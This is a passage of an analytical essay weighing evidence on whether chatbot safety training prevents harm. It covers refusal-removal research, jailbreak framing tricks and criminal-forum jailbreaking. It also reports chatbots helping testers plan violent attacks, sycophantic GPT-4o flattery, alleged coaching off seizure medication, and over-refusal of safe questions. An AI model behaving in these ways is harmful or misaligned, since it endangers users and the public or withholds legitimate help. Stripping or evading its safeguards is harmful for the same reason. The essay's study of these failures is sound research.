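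Anthropic reported the same ordering in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where the model trained on both kinds of data was "significantly more harmless than the helpful model". For the paper's new method, the researchers started with assistants that people had trained only to be helpful, then tried to make them harmless as well.

It is difficult to say how much more harmless the trained models are in units that would help estimate prevented harm. Bai and colleagues scored their models with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A 200-point lead means that crowdworkers would prefer the higher-rated model's reply about 76% of the time. Suppose one model gives a complete plan for a burglary and another gives the same plan without the advice on where to sell the jewellery. Crowdworkers could pick the second as less harmful every time, which would give it an enormous lead, even though a burglar could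 get a plan from either model. The formula for prevented harm requires the share of requests that receive usable help, which can't be calculated from ratings of this kind.

The judgements were also noisy. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. Because the crowdworkers always picked the worse reply in the harmlessness conversations, the model learned what to avoid without seeing really good answers to dangerous requests. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they informally called a "hostage negotiator". Their data mostly taught the model to decline, and some early versions recommended therapy to anyone who sounded displeased.

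That missing skill matters for preventing harm because users who change their minds have no reason to take the same request to another chatbot, as they could after a flat refusal. Training that dissuades people could in principle prevent harm even where many other chatbots are available, so it would be useful for developers to measure dissuasion separately from refusal.

In Anthropic's paper, Bai and colleagues also tried a statistical check that flags requests unlike the ordinary ones in the helpfulness data. It could reject most harmful requests after seeing few or no examples of them. Because the two safeguards overlap, a company using such a check would have gained less from the harmlessness training than the comparison of the two models suggests.

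### Matched pairs, and how refusals come off

It is easier to separate the effects of training from those of filters in models with public weights, because researchers can run them without the company's other protections. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) used two pairs of models that share an architecture, where one model in each pair has had safety training. The clearer comparison is between a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of it trained further on about 15,000 examples. About 10,000 of these were plainly harmful requests, and the rest were attempts to trick the model. The second pair is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-trained model built from the version of Llama that Meta had already taught to follow instructions, so safety training may not be the only difference between them.

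Zong and colleagues kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the untrained model answered. The trained model therefore refuses all 30 prompts in each of their test sets, and the untrained model refuses none. These results show that such prompts exist, but not how often either model refuses in general.

To find where in the network the refusals come from, the researchers copied parts of the trained model's weights into the untrained one and counted how many of the 30 prompts the hybrid refused. Each layer of these networks has an attention part, which carries information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word's information separately. Copying all the feed-forward weights produced far more refusals than copying all the attention weights. The columns are three collections of harmful prompts.

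| Weights copied from the trained model | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek pair, attention | 5 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DeepSeek pair, feed-forward | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Llama pair, attention | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama pair, feed-forward | 21 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

When the researchers added the feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, the same block near the middle of the network was the most useful one to add first in all six trials. Adding more blocks did not always help and sometimes reduced refusals. With the DeepSeek pair, adding the feed-forward weights also led the model to refuse 11 of 30 harmless requests.

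The experiment confirms that training alone, without a filter, can turn an answer into a refusal. It also helps explain why refusals are fragile. If refusing depends heavily on some parts of the network, changing those parts can undo it while leaving most of the model's knowledge intact. Zong and colleagues cite several earlier studies that support this. In some, modest further training weakened a model's refusals, even when nobody intended it to. In another, researchers suppressed refusals by removing a single pattern from the model's internal activity. Another found that the weights critical to refusals made up about 3% of the total.

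Further training can therefore remove most of a model's refusals, as Narayanan and colleagues warned. If the weights are public, the fall in compliance that the developer measures at release is the most the original training can achieve against people who know how to do this. Once they share an altered copy, that training achieves nothing against those who download it. If a company keeps the weights private, users can still look for wordings that get past the refusals.

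### Ten chatbots on the market

Most people use models as finished products. In November and December 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning organisation, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten popular chatbots while posing as 13-year-old boys planning violence, and collected 720 responses. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the researchers put clues to the user's intentions in the prompts, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of "incels", an online subculture of men hostile to women. They then asked about places to attack and weapons to use.

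On average the chatbots gave practical help about 75% of the time and discouraged the user in 12% of cases, but the products varied widely. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports a figure of 61% for ChatGPT. Only two products refused more often than not. *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a blog post that copies out the CCDH report's key findings, gives refusal rates of 68% for Anthropic's Claude and 54% for Snapchat's My AI. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, also encouraged violence in seven cases.

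Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of its responses, more than it refused, so in at least 8% it discouraged the user without refusing. If each chatbot supplied an equal share of the responses, Claude accounts for 7.6 of the 12 percentage points in the overall average, and the other nine discouraged violence in only about 5% of theirs. At the end of 2025, few chatbots yet behaved like the "hostage negotiator" that Bai and colleagues had in mind.

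The companies disputed the results or said they were out of date. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" (the Irish Examiner's article does not give its reasons) and said it had since updated its model to better detect and refuse violent requests. Google said the researchers had tested an older model, and Meta said it had fixed the problem. Updates don't change what the chatbots did in December, but the percentages may no longer describe the products. Gizmodo found the results striking but "limited in their scope and statistical rigor". There were only 18 scenarios, all from one team, so the percentages could change a good deal if someone else wrote the prompts. The category of practical help is also broad. It includes both a high school campus map, which ChatGPT supplied, and Gemini's advice that metal shrapnel is usually more lethal, though the two would hardly help an attacker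 equally.

Kaun (2026), presenting the research for CCDH in May, argued that Claude "proves that guardrails are technically possible" and that most companies choose not to use them. The first claim is fair if "guardrails" means everything a company does to make its product safer. But crediting the gap between Claude and Perplexity to ethics-based training in particular would be a mistake, because the two also differ in almost everything else, including their underlying models, system prompts and filters. Perplexity is built around web search, which makes it a natural tool for finding an address or a shop.

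Snapchat's My AI, launched in 2023 on OpenAI's technology, refused in 54% of responses, so it helped in at most 46%, while ChatGPT helped in 61%. If My AI still ran on OpenAI's models in late 2025, much of that difference probably came from something Snapchat added, perhaps a stricter system prompt. The Irish Examiner quotes one My AI refusal as "I am programmed to be a harmless AI assistant". That wording would fit such a prompt, but a trained model might produce the same sentence without that instruction.

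To isolate the effect of training, someone would have to ask Claude the same questions with and without its harmlessness training, keeping the system prompt, filters and search tools the same. Only Anthropic can run that test, but the outside figures do set some upper limits. Perplexity helped every time, so its safeguards, whatever they were, blocked none of these requests. ChatGPT's safeguards together can have reduced its compliance by at most 39 percentage points, about half the 80-point drop in the invented example. These limits cover everything each company did, including training, and the true effect is lower if the model would have failed to help with some requests anyway. The safeguards may also have made some of the help vaguer without preventing it, which a count of helpful responses would miss.

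Newer training does not always produce safer answers either. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it introduced "safe completions", a method meant to replace many flat refusals with answers that stay within safe limits. CCDH researchers then tried prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. According to Kaun, 53% of GPT-5's responses contained harmful content, compared with 43% of the older model's. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so this comparison, like the one between companies, cannot isolate the effect of that training. It still suggests that we should not assume each round of training reduces harmful output, at least by CCDH's standard.

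### Test prompts and real requests

All these tests use requests that somebody wrote or selected to be difficult. Bai and colleagues paid people to provoke the model, Zong and colleagues discarded every harmful prompt on which their two models behaved alike, and the CCDH researchers made the user's intentions obvious. Someone planning a real attack may be more careful. In CCDH's earlier tests on self-harm and drugs, users could get past ChatGPT's safeguards by claiming the information was for a friend or a presentation. A model that refuses 90% of openly violent requests might refuse far fewer requests that are carefully worded.

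Ouyang and colleagues looked at prompts from real customers. Their contractors marked whether each answer contained violent or sexual content, gave harmful advice, or encouraged abuse or self-harm. Such answers were so rare that the researchers could not find a statistically significant difference between the models. These customers were early users experimenting on a test page, and OpenAI had picked most of them from a waiting list, so they are a poor guide to the hundreds of millions of people who now use chatbots. Harmful answers too rare to show up in a sample of that size can still occur many times a day among that many people. But the result is a useful corrective to refusal rates of 68% or 90%, which apply only to the small fraction of conversations in which users request something the model is trained to refuse.

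Earlier in the project, the contractors had also judged whether each output was "potentially harmful". OpenAI's researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. A toxic passage, they noted, could do harm in a public chatbot but help train a program that detects toxicity. In effect, they had tried to infer the second condition, a different outcome, from the first, a different answer, and had concluded that nobody could do so by reading the answers.

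A refusal rate also doesn't measure what the user does next. A boy who doesn't get a campus map from a chatbot may find one on the school's website. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had earlier banned the attacker's ChatGPT account for breaking its rules. Security Management cites an Associated Press report that she opened a second account and kept talking to the chatbot before the attack. A ban is usually more drastic than a refusal, but this one did not keep her off ChatGPT. The family of a critically wounded child has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave the attacker "information, guidance, and assistance", so whether the conversations contributed to the shooting is now a matter for a court.

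## Has it made ordinary users safer?

Most people who use a chatbot never ask for anything its developer wants it to refuse. If the training protects them, it does so by changing how the chatbot responds when they are lonely, ill, frightened or mistaken. Few of them would seek a worse answer elsewhere, so the main question is whether a better answer changes what happens to them. The training could also hurt users who trust the chatbot, by making it flatter them or refuse their requests.

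### Sydney, Windsor and Belgium

Defenders of the training often begin with chatbots that supposedly lacked it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot is shaky evidence of what happens without RLHF, because the forum guess that it had none remains unconfirmed. Microsoft opened the chatbot to testers on 7 February 2023. Within ten days its Sydney persona had professed love to the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, urged him to leave his wife, and threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions. Microsoft confirmed in March that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, but how the company trained it is much less clear.

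The reported harm from Sydney was mostly alarm and distress. Microsoft noticed that the trouble tended to come in long sessions, so its first remedy, on 17 February, was to limit conversations to five exchanges rather than to change the model's training. That limit may have helped end Sydney's outbursts, so RLHF may not deserve all the credit.

The Windsor case predates ChatGPT. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the castle grounds with a loaded crossbow. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion he called Sarai, and when he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. Replika then mixed scripted lines with text from language models, and its maker, Luka, advertised it as a companion "always on your side". Luka has published little about any training to make it harmless. A model with such training would probably have answered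 Chail differently. But he created Sarai only in December, and earlier that year he had applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards to get close to the royal family. The chatbot may have strengthened his resolve, but it can hardly have given him the idea. Nobody was injured, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years.

In the Belgian case, a man in his thirties, whom the press called Pierre, took his own life in early 2023 after about six weeks of conversations, largely about his fear of climate change, with a character named Eliza on the app Chai. His widow, who showed the conversations to a newspaper, believes he would still be alive without them. Eliza ran on GPT-J, an open base model that the app's owner, Chai Research, had trained further. One of the company's founders said the company's own work had made the model more emotional, fun and engaging.

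Chai Research had trained Eliza to hold people's attention, apparently without comparable effort to make it safe for someone in despair. Of the three examples, it is the closest to a chatbot that lacks only the ethics-based training, and it is the best one for defenders of that training. But the causal claim still depends on a widow's judgement about a man who was already severely anxious. She may well be right, but nobody can test what would have happened over those six weeks with a better chatbot.

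### Retraining ChatGPT for people in distress

Comparing versions of one product is more informative than comparing anecdotes about different products. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to users who show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies with help from clinicians, then used them to train and test the model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal answers, rated the answers of different models or gave advice.

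In one published example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The new model replies, without mocking him, that no aircraft can do that, then offers exercises to calm the panic and suggests that he talk to a friend, a doctor or a crisis line. This response is much closer to the "hostage negotiator" that Bai and colleagues wanted in 2022 than to a refusal.

OpenAI reported three kinds of improvement. In the table, the fall measured in real traffic is relative to the 15 August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o.

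| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in undesired answers, real traffic | Fall in undesired answers, clinicians' ratings | Automated test score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

These small percentages represent many people. In April 2025 OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put weekly users at 500 million, and 0.15% of that is 750,000 people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate is rough because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a detector for something this rare will flag many people who are in no danger. But even if the true number is a fifth of that, few institutions are in contact with so many people at risk.

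The automated scores are the most impressive figures but probably the least informative. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models did the grading, and the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. A new model would probably score higher than an old one on a test made from the old one's failures, even if it made just as many mistakes elsewhere. OpenAI warns that the error rates are not typical of real traffic.

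The clinicians' ratings seem more trustworthy than the automated mental health test, and they show a smaller gain. Failures on the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, but the clinicians found a drop of only 39%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with an earlier GPT-5. That should have made the clinicians' drop larger, if anything, because OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The two evaluations used different conversations, so the figures need not agree exactly, but the gap is large. The clinicians rated a little over 1,800 answers and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, compared with 50% for coin tosses. OpenAI recruited them and does not say whether they knew which model wrote each answer.

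The figures for real traffic don't isolate the effect of the training. Around the same time, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It credits the 65% fall in bad answers about suicide to "additional safeguards and the improved model." The comparison is also between two ethics-trained models, so it can show what an extra round of training added but not what earlier rounds achieved.

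OpenAI also doesn't say how common undesired answers were to begin with. Suppose each of the 750,000 people gets one answer a week that matters, and the share of bad ones fell by 65%, from 10% to 3.5%. That would be about 49,000 fewer bad answers a week, or 2.5 million a year. If one bad answer in 100,000 leads to a death that a good answer would have averted, the update saves about 25 lives a year. But if the share fell from 1% to 0.35%, and one bad answer in a million leads to such a death, it saves one life every four years. These starting shares and risks are invented, and the published figures are consistent with either result. They are also consistent with no lives saved, because OpenAI didn't report what users did after the conversation, such as whether they called a hotline, saw a doctor or hurt themselves.

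Even so, this is better evidence than the screenshots and anecdotes that make up much of the argument. Clinicians judged that the newer model gave people in crisis fewer bad answers, which supports the first of the three conditions. It seems reasonable to expect some benefit when that many vulnerable people get better answers, but this expectation is based on general ideas about crisis support, not on OpenAI's measurements.

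### How training on approval can harm

OpenAI's own training probably caused some of the problems it had to fix. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) described uncritical praise for almost any idea, including harmful ones.

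During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals for such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

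A simplified version with invented scores shows how this can happen. Let w be the weight on users' thumbs, so that

reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × thumbs score

Suppose a candid reply to a bad business plan has a primary score of 2 and a thumbs score of 0, because users don't enjoy reading it. A flattering reply has a primary score of 1 and a thumbs score of 3. With w at 0.1, the candid reply scores 1.8 overall and the flattering one 1.2, so training favours candour. At 0.25 they tie. At 0.4 the flattering reply scores 1.8 and the candid one 1.2, so training makes the model more likely to flatter, even though the developer has not told it to and each signal still measures the same thing.

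OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, as expected given that OpenAI had trained it partly on what users liked. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers and released it, a decision it later called wrong.

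Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The full update was in use for less than a week, though among hundreds of millions of people. In its account, OpenAI listed mental health, over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns but gave no count of injuries.

The deaths that later led to lawsuits don't fit the dates of this episode very well, though people sometimes connect them. Adam Raine, the California teenager in the best-known case, died on 11 April, two weeks before the release. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man, killed his mother and himself in August, more than three months after the rollback. The plaintiffs blame GPT-4o's agreeableness over months of use, and the April version was at most an extreme form of that trait.

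Sycophancy is strong evidence that RLHF doesn't protect users by itself, but it's weaker evidence against ethics-based training. A thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer, not whether the answer was ethical, and a helpful-only model trained on the same ratings would flatter people at least as much. But if Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues are right that a chatbot's warm manner invites misplaced trust, the ethical part of the training may also cause some of the harm. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train models on the same user feedback, with and without the harmlessness data, and compare how they treat confused or deluded users over long conversations.

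### The wrongful-death suits

Several families say that chatbots with plenty of ethics-based training contributed to a death. Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. Raine's parents then sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that its systems detected how serious their son's conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). Seven more suits followed in November, for six adults and one teenager. The plaintiffs said ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems (Fortune, 2025).

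OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death. It said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also blamed his "misuse" of the product (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*).

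If OpenAI's figure is right, it complicates both sides' arguments, because the training did what it was meant to do more than 100 times and the boy still died. A count of good answers is a poor measure of safety, particularly if those answers came in between the harmful ones the family alleges. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but they don't settle whether it contributed to his death, since a chatbot's words could matter most to someone already at risk.

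Soelberg's estate claims that ChatGPT fed his delusions and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge ruled on whether it could run alongside a separate state suit on behalf of his mother's estate, and did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death. The judge did say that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide.

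Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, more than six months after the October 2025 retraining. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claim that over three months ChatGPT moved from discussing Stoicism to reinforcing troubling ideas about life and death. If their account is accurate, the retraining did not prevent a failure of the kind it was meant to reduce. That would be consistent with OpenAI's figures, because a 65% fall in bad answers leaves about a third of them.

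The other case concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her seizure medication in about 25 days and urged her not to tell her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it has since discontinued the model, which it removed from the consumer app the day after she died. The allegations are unproven, but the case illustrates that retraining one model leaves the others unchanged. Four months after the update to GPT-5, people could still choose GPT-4o, and some preferred it.

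Much of what the families object to is OpenAI's failure to intervene, rather than how it trained the model. The Raines complain that OpenAI let the conversations continue. Habib's parents say it alerted nobody after their son brought up suicide 23 days before his death. A model can learn to suggest that a boy talk to his mother, but calling her requires a monitoring system and someone to act on the alert. If such a system had worked in these cases, the credit would have gone to monitoring rather than training.

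Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Four new private suits arrived the same day, and the lawyers expect them to join a California proceeding that already combines many of the earlier ones. The states' main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They might win by proving that the company misled parents, without proving that a better-trained model would have saved any particular child. The complaints may also describe an older product, since in August OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. The states answer that new safeguards do not establish that ChatGPT is now safe enough, and the advocacy group Common Sense Media has questioned whether the safeguards work, according to Outlook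 India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*.

We can't work out from the number of lawsuits whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. About nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, there would be roughly 45,000 suicides a year among 500 million ChatGPT users even if chatbots had no effect, and many of those people would have used ChatGPT shortly before they died. Some of their conversations would look terrible in court. Someone a chatbot persuaded to call a friend has no reason to sue and will rarely appear in any record. We can still learn a lot from the lawsuits about how a chatbot fails, especially when the full logs become public.

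### The cost of refusing

Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. Wan's parents argue that prescription advice deserved the same hard limit. If their account of the conversations is right, such a limit could well have saved her.

A ban would also have turned away many other people. IBTimes UK cites OpenAI's figure of more than 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If only 1% of them ask about a prescription, a ban would refuse more than three million people a week. Most would lose little, but some would be patients who have missed two doses and have no doctor to call on a Sunday. Anyone who prefers the ban has to believe that it prevents more harm by stopping bad advice than it causes by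 stopping good advice.

Researchers have measured how often models refuse harmless requests, but not how often those refusals hurt anyone. XSTest, a 2023 test, includes 250 safe questions that sound dangerous. Meta's Llama 2 flatly refused 38% of them with its original system prompt and 14% without it, so the prompt accounted for more than half of the refusals in the first case, and training presumably for most of the rest. GPT-4 refused only about 6%, which shows that refusing too much is avoidable. These models are old and the questions were designed to provoke mistaken refusals, so the rates don't apply to ordinary conversations today.

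Developers can easily miss this problem if they only look for unsafe answers. The main score in OpenAI's addendum measures whether a model avoided producing disallowed content. A chatbot that answered every mention of suicide with "I can't discuss this" would get a perfect score, but it would presumably fail the broader standard OpenAI's clinicians applied, which includes responding with empathy.

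The two kinds of error are hardest to trade off in conversations about suicide. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes the Raines' lawyer, who accuses OpenAI of twice changing the Model Spec to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. But a chatbot that ends the conversation may leave someone alone in a crisis, and OpenAI later retrained its models, on the advice of clinicians, to engage more. Whether engaging is safer than refusing probably depends on how well the model does it after several hours of conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI said its safeguards needed to handle long conversations better, and in October it reported that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable in a difficult set of them.

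Substitution also affects this argument. Someone refused a legitimate medical answer can try a search engine or a pharmacist, and the easier that is, the less harm the refusal does. So a critic who thinks refusals are useless against criminals because everything is available elsewhere should expect them to do only modest harm to patients, while a defender who thinks refusals stop many people from getting dangerous information should worry about the patients they stop too. Patients and criminals may differ in persistence. A frightened patient may give up sooner than a determined criminal, for example, but the direction of any difference isn't obvious and needs evidence.

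### Would filters have caught the failures?

All these cases became known because something went wrong. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviewed such failures. From more than 700 reported incidents involving AI systems, it kept 68 conversations in which a text chatbot in real use had caused trouble for the organisation running it, and a large part of which was public. In one, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist. *RealHarm* also includes a corrected version of each conversation, with the user's words unchanged, to test whether moderation systems raise false alarms.

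They then ran ten moderation filters on both sets. Commercial services from OpenAI, Microsoft and others caught 10% to 50% of the 68 bad conversations. More specialised systems mostly did moderately well but raised many more false alarms. General-purpose language models did best when the researchers gave them a list of hazards and asked them to judge the whole conversation.

Even these low figures may overstate how well the filters work. For systems that could not process a whole conversation, the researchers counted a bad conversation as caught if any message in it set off the filter, including the user's own. In the corrected versions, they checked only the chatbot's messages. A filter that flagged an alarming question, whatever the chatbot answered, could therefore get credit for catching the bad conversation without registering a false alarm on the corrected one. Whether flagging a message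 prevents harm also depends on what the company does next.

RealHarm can't be used to measure how often ethics-based training works, because it includes only failures and leaves out conversations in which the training succeeded. Some of the chatbots, such as Microsoft's Tay of 2016, also predate RLHF for language models. Le Jeune and colleagues say the set is too small to serve as a quantitative benchmark. Replaying the users' messages to a matched pair of models would be a better test of training, but it would become less exact after the first reply, since a real user would have answered a different chatbot differently.

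The results help show how much of the harm prevented should be credited to training and how much to filters. In the invented example of a company with both, the filter caught 80% of harmful answers, so it would have blocked most of those the training prevented. If real filters catch only 10–50% of the failures that affect ordinary users, they would block far fewer of them, and a company that dropped the training could not rely on its filter to make up for it. However, some of these chatbots may already have had filters, in which case the set contains only the failures that got past them.

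In their summary, Le Jeune and colleagues classify 33% of failures as misinformation, the largest share, 7% as violent or toxic content, and 5% as the misguidance of vulnerable people. These shares reflect what journalists and users publicised and what embarrassed a company, so they are a poor measure of how much people suffered. A private conversation that ends in a death may never become public. But false statements are clearly a common chatbot failure for ordinary users, and OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5 for sensitive conversations did not reduce them. On a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, the retrained model answered 44% correctly, compared with 46% for the version it replaced, and its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%.

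## Has it hindered fraud, hacking and propaganda?

Researchers have only begun to study what fraudsters, hackers and propagandists do when a chatbot refuses to help them. Most of the evidence comes from criminal forums and from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned.

### What cybercriminals tell each other

The fullest study of the forums is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026). The researchers used CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground and dark-web forums, on subjects from hacking to romance scams. They searched it for keywords related to AI and its best-known products, and found 97,895 threads that began between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and December 2025.

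Two of the researchers read 3,203 of these threads closely. They drew 600 at random, and a language model picked the rest because they seemed to be about AI-assisted coding. About a fifth of the model's picks were irrelevant. The model almost always failed to distinguish people whom AI had helped overcome an obstacle from people who were only discussing the subject, so the researchers ignored its labels. They later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and analysed a new sample of 575 threads.

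At first, forum users had some success with jailbreaks, which get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. After late 2024, they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many said that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were more lenient than American ones. Others turned to open models running on their own computers, where an old jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model. Those models were slower, needed powerful hardware and generally gave much worse answers. In the first half of 2026, jailbreaking was still a major topic, and the methods had become more elaborate.

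Hughes and colleagues call this compelling evidence that guardrails, their word for the companies' protections in general, are useful. They concede that people can often get round guardrails fairly easily, but they think doing so takes enough time and money to stop novices from using chatbots for crime on a large scale. They compare this to whack-a-mole policing, which can look futile because new criminal services replace the ones that close, but which makes the business more expensive to run and limits its growth.

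Guardrails that can be bypassed can still deter some crime, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a petty fraudster makes $300 a week from ten hours' work and needs help that chatbots refuse to give. If he has to spend another ten hours a week finding a jailbreak that still works, his pay falls from $30 an hour to $15, and he may well give up. The extra ten hours would matter little to a gang that expects $300,000 from a single company. So if the researchers are right, guardrails mostly prevent small crimes that many people would otherwise commit, and the researchers themselves say that guardrails cannot deter motivated attackers.

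The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a press statement about the study, goes further and describes guardrails as having significant effects "in reducing harm". The researchers observed frustration among forum users, which is weaker evidence of reduced harm than a count of victims would be. The statement also warns that these communities have had some success in manipulating the mainstream chatbots. It says the findings passed peer review before a workshop in June 2026, so that review cannot have covered the data from July.

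### Did the refusals hold them back?

Perhaps few criminals wanted the help that models are trained to refuse. Most cybercrime already relies on scripts, website templates and attack services that people can buy or download, and Hughes and colleagues found that beginners got more use out of those than out of a chatbot. Skilled users did benefit from AI, but mainly for ordinary programming, which no model is trained to refuse. The researchers found no credible account of a language model discovering a new security flaw or meaningfully improving a piece of malware. Even people who tried models sold without refusals mostly reported that the models were not much use. In the formula for prevented harm, this suggests a very low chance that the help would have led to harm.

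Timing could help decide between the two explanations. If refusals were what held beginners back, more beginners should have succeeded while jailbreaks were plentiful, and fewer afterwards. The researchers describe no such rise and fall. But the models of 2023 also wrote much worse code than those of 2026, so forbidden help was easiest to get when it was least useful. It seems plausible that both explanations are right, with weak models limiting beginners at first and refusals mattering more as the models improved, though the forum posts can't confirm this. Beginners were still complaining in 2026, when the models were far better, that they could not get anything useful out of them without expertise, even for legal coding.

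The constant search for jailbreaks is the best evidence of real demand, since people do not usually spend time looking for something they have no use for. But some of the interest was recreational. Forum users enjoyed getting a chatbot to talk about illicit subjects at all, and the conversations they posted were mostly very general. The researchers compare this to other ways newcomers act out being a hacker, such as buying trivial criminal services. There was also an active trade in chatbot accounts, but many buyers just wanted a cheap way to get around the usage limits.

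Forum discussion is also an uncertain guide to what people do. Someone with a profitable method has a reason to keep it quiet, and discussion can die down because a technique has failed or because everybody now knows how to use it. Hughes and colleagues read the steady fall in threads about AI-written articles as a probable sign of success, and the scarcity of working jailbreaks as a sign of difficulty. Users' own reports support the second reading, since they said outright that they were having trouble. The researchers also argue that if chatbots had made hacking much easier, somebody would have started selling guides and tools based on them, as forum members have done with earlier techniques, but they found almost none. They cite a smaller study of 160 threads by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, which likewise found that forum users mostly tried to jailbreak or adopt mainstream products, and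 had little success with AI tools made for crime.

This argument works only for the small-time criminals who use open forums. Intelligence services, invitation-only groups and organised gangs have no need to advertise their methods to strangers. The study leaves them out almost entirely, although they are responsible for many of the most damaging attacks. The researchers acknowledge that some petty criminals may also have moved to Discord or Telegram.

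Crediting the training in particular is even harder. A known jailbreak keeps working on an open model that someone runs at home, where the training is the only protection, but soon stops working on ChatGPT or Claude. The difference must come from something the companies do after release. They may retrain the model, or they may change a filter or system prompt, which is quicker and would fit repairs that arrive within days. Forum users also asked for services to help them evade bans, so bans evidently cause them trouble. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the safeguards as a whole make misuse harder, but rather weak evidence about how much harder the training alone would make it.

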